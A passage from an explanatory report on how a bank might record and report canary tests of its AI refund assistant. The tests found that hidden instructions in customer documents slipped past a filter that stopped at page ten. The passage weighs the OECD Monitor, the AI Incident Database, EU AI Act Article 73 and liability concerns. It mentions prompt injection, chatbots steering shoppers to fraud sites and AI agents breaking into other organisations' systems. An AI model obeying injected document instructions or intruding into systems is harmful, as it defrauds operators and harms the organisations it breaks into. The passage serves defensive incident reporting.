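For now, the bank's finding can reach the Monitor only if it appears in the news. If the bank published an account, a newspaper might report it, but the Monitor's models would then classify the newspaper's version, which might omit that the finding was a test result.

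A November entry in the OECD's Monitor covers a study by the company Podqi of how often chatbots recommend fake or risky shopping websites. The study reported rates of 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini. The OECD labelled this an incident on the grounds that the study confirmed that harm was occurring. The Monitor's summary mentions only exposure to potential fraud, and no shopper who lost money, so on that description the finding looks more like a hazard. The bank's 15% rate of refund proposals could easily be labelled an incident too, and an international database would then wrongly record that a fraud took place at the bank.

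The AI Incident Database accepts submissions, which people review before they are added. It covers near harms as well as harms, so it may be a better place for a finding the bank is willing to make public. The bank can also fill in the OECD form for its own records. If the Monitor opens to submissions, or a national authority adopts the form, the bank will already have its past findings in the right format.

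### What the news reports show

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the Monitor's media reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and measures each theme's share of the coverage over time. It finds that some themes receive a growing share, some receive a shrinking share, and others attract attention intermittently.

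Measuring incidents as a share of AI news accounts for growth in coverage. The OECD's overview describes an exponential increase in AI incidents, but its Monitor page shows that they have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither figure shows whether AI systems have become safer or more dangerous per use, because that would require knowing how much people use them.

If a scandal about fake videos doubles the coverage of synthetic media, privacy's share of coverage falls even if the number of privacy cases stays the same. The results are therefore most useful for seeing what worries journalists and their readers. Prompt injections against banks could increase considerably without affecting these figures, because a bank that loses money on a few refunds has little reason to tell a newspaper.

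According to *ОЕСР* (2026), a summary of the paper written by НРАТ, Ukraine's national repository of academic texts, large AI companies track incidents and share some information about them but keep most of it confidential. Court rulings and news reports give only a partial picture. Canary findings are among the least visible cases because a successful test harms no one who might complain or sue.

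### The Hiroshima Process

The OECD also runs a voluntary reporting framework through which AI developers describe their own practices. It launched the framework in February 2025 so that these practices could be compared with the code of conduct that the G7's Hiroshima Process produced for organisations developing advanced AI systems. The OECD has published preliminary findings from the submissions of 20 organisations.

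Unlike the incident form, these submissions are for explaining how a developer tests its systems and handles incidents in general. The developer can say that it continues testing after release without giving the number of tests, the miss rate or an example of a failure. The bank would learn from such a statement that its supplier has a testing programme, but not whether the programme works.

The bank's supplier could take part. The code is not mainly meant for organisations like the bank, which only builds on the supplier's model, but the bank can still use the supplier's submission when it negotiates permission for its canaries. If the submission describes tests run after release, the bank can ask whether they cover hidden instructions in documents, how often they run, and whether the supplier tells customers about misses.

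Developers' other publications may not fill the gap. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of a review of AI companies, found that OpenAI regularly published detailed reports on people who misused its systems, but found no information about a framework for reporting serious incidents. The misuse reports name the groups involved and count the accounts OpenAI banned, so they mostly concern what outsiders did, whereas a canary finding concerns a failure of the operator's own defences.

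### The EU's binding duty

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. According to the law firm Jones Walker, providers have two to fifteen days to report, depending on the type and severity of the incident.

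The Act's definition of a serious incident resembles the OECD's. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, lists death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Rights infringements don't have to be serious to count. But the harm must have occurred, so Article 73 doesn't cover hazards.

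| Canary result | OECD category | Report under Article 73, if the system were high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Filter catches the canary | None | No |
| Canary missed, no harm | Hazard | No |
| Customer waits two weeks for €40 | Probably an incident | No, because the harm to property isn't serious |
| Customer's fundamental rights infringed because of a canary | Incident | Yes |

The bank's refund assistant is probably not high-risk in any case. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, explains in *New application dates high risk AI system rules* that the Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. The assistant does neither, since it answers complaints and proposes refunds.

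Another exception would apply if the bank built a credit-scoring system. *Article 73* requires providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws to report only infringements of fundamental rights. DORA requires banks to report major technology incidents. If that duty counts as equivalent, the bank would report mainly cases such as discrimination against loan applicants under Article 73.

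Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, an online copy of the provision, gives the start date as August 2, 2026, and the amendments of July 2026 did not change it. The amendments postponed only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains, and Article 73 is in a later chapter.

But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Under Article 113, those rules apply to listed uses such as credit scoring only from December 2, 2027. Article 73 has been in force for four months, but it is hard to see which of those systems it covers before that date. A cautious provider could already report serious incidents. One that waits until December 2027 would have a reasonable argument, though an authority might disagree.

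Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems on the market before the new date have to meet the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. The amendments also direct some reports to the EU's AI Office instead of national authorities, mainly when one company provides both the general-purpose model and the system built on it. This change wouldn't affect the bank, because it uses another company's model.

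The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) included a draft form and a request for examples of how Article 73 of the AI Act overlaps with other reporting duties. The consultation closed on November 7, 2025, and the Commission does not appear to have published a final version. The final version could still explain how to treat harm caused by a provider's own test. The Act excludes testing before release from its scope, but the exclusion doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, so a provider can't assume that a canary in production is exempt.

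### Why companies report so little

Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and expected companies and governments to build and share their own collections. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) concedes that after eight years this has not happened as hoped, and mainly blames legal liability.

An incident report documents harm, which anyone suing for damages has to prove. A court can order a company to hand over its internal records, so a frank account of what went wrong may become the plaintiff's best evidence. The companies that understand their failures best therefore have the strongest reason not to write them down. McGregor points to a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable for harm from social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending.

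Governments could collect the reports instead, but McGregor expects powerful companies to resist a register that makes them easier to sue. Sharing information about security weaknesses is less contentious because governments have done it for decades and most people accept that it helps everyone. McGregor therefore advises governments to begin with AI security incidents and label them as such. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026, would define a wider range of terms, including vulnerabilities, hazards and safety incidents, and aims to create a path to federal reporting.

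Liability is a convincing explanation for silence about harm, and it fits what experts told the US Government Accountability Office about companies' reluctance to share information on AI tools. But liability doesn't always prevent disclosure. A month after McGregor's essay, OpenAI and Anthropic both published detailed accounts of their agents breaking into other organisations' systems. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in to its own systems, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long. Anthropic's case is better evidence against a purely legal explanation, because the company searched its own records and reported intrusions that the first two organisations it reached had not noticed.

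McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. Many companies already keep records that serve a similar purpose without mentioning harm, such as bug reports and user complaints. The bank's canary log is another such record. It describes a failed test and a repair, with no injured customer, so the bank has less to fear from writing it than from writing an incident report.

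The log could still matter in court if a fraudster later used the same weakness, because it would show when the bank learned that its filter stopped at page ten. The log would support the bank's defence if the bank repaired the filter that week. If the bank left the filter alone for six months, a customer's lawyer could use the log as written proof that the bank knew about the weakness.
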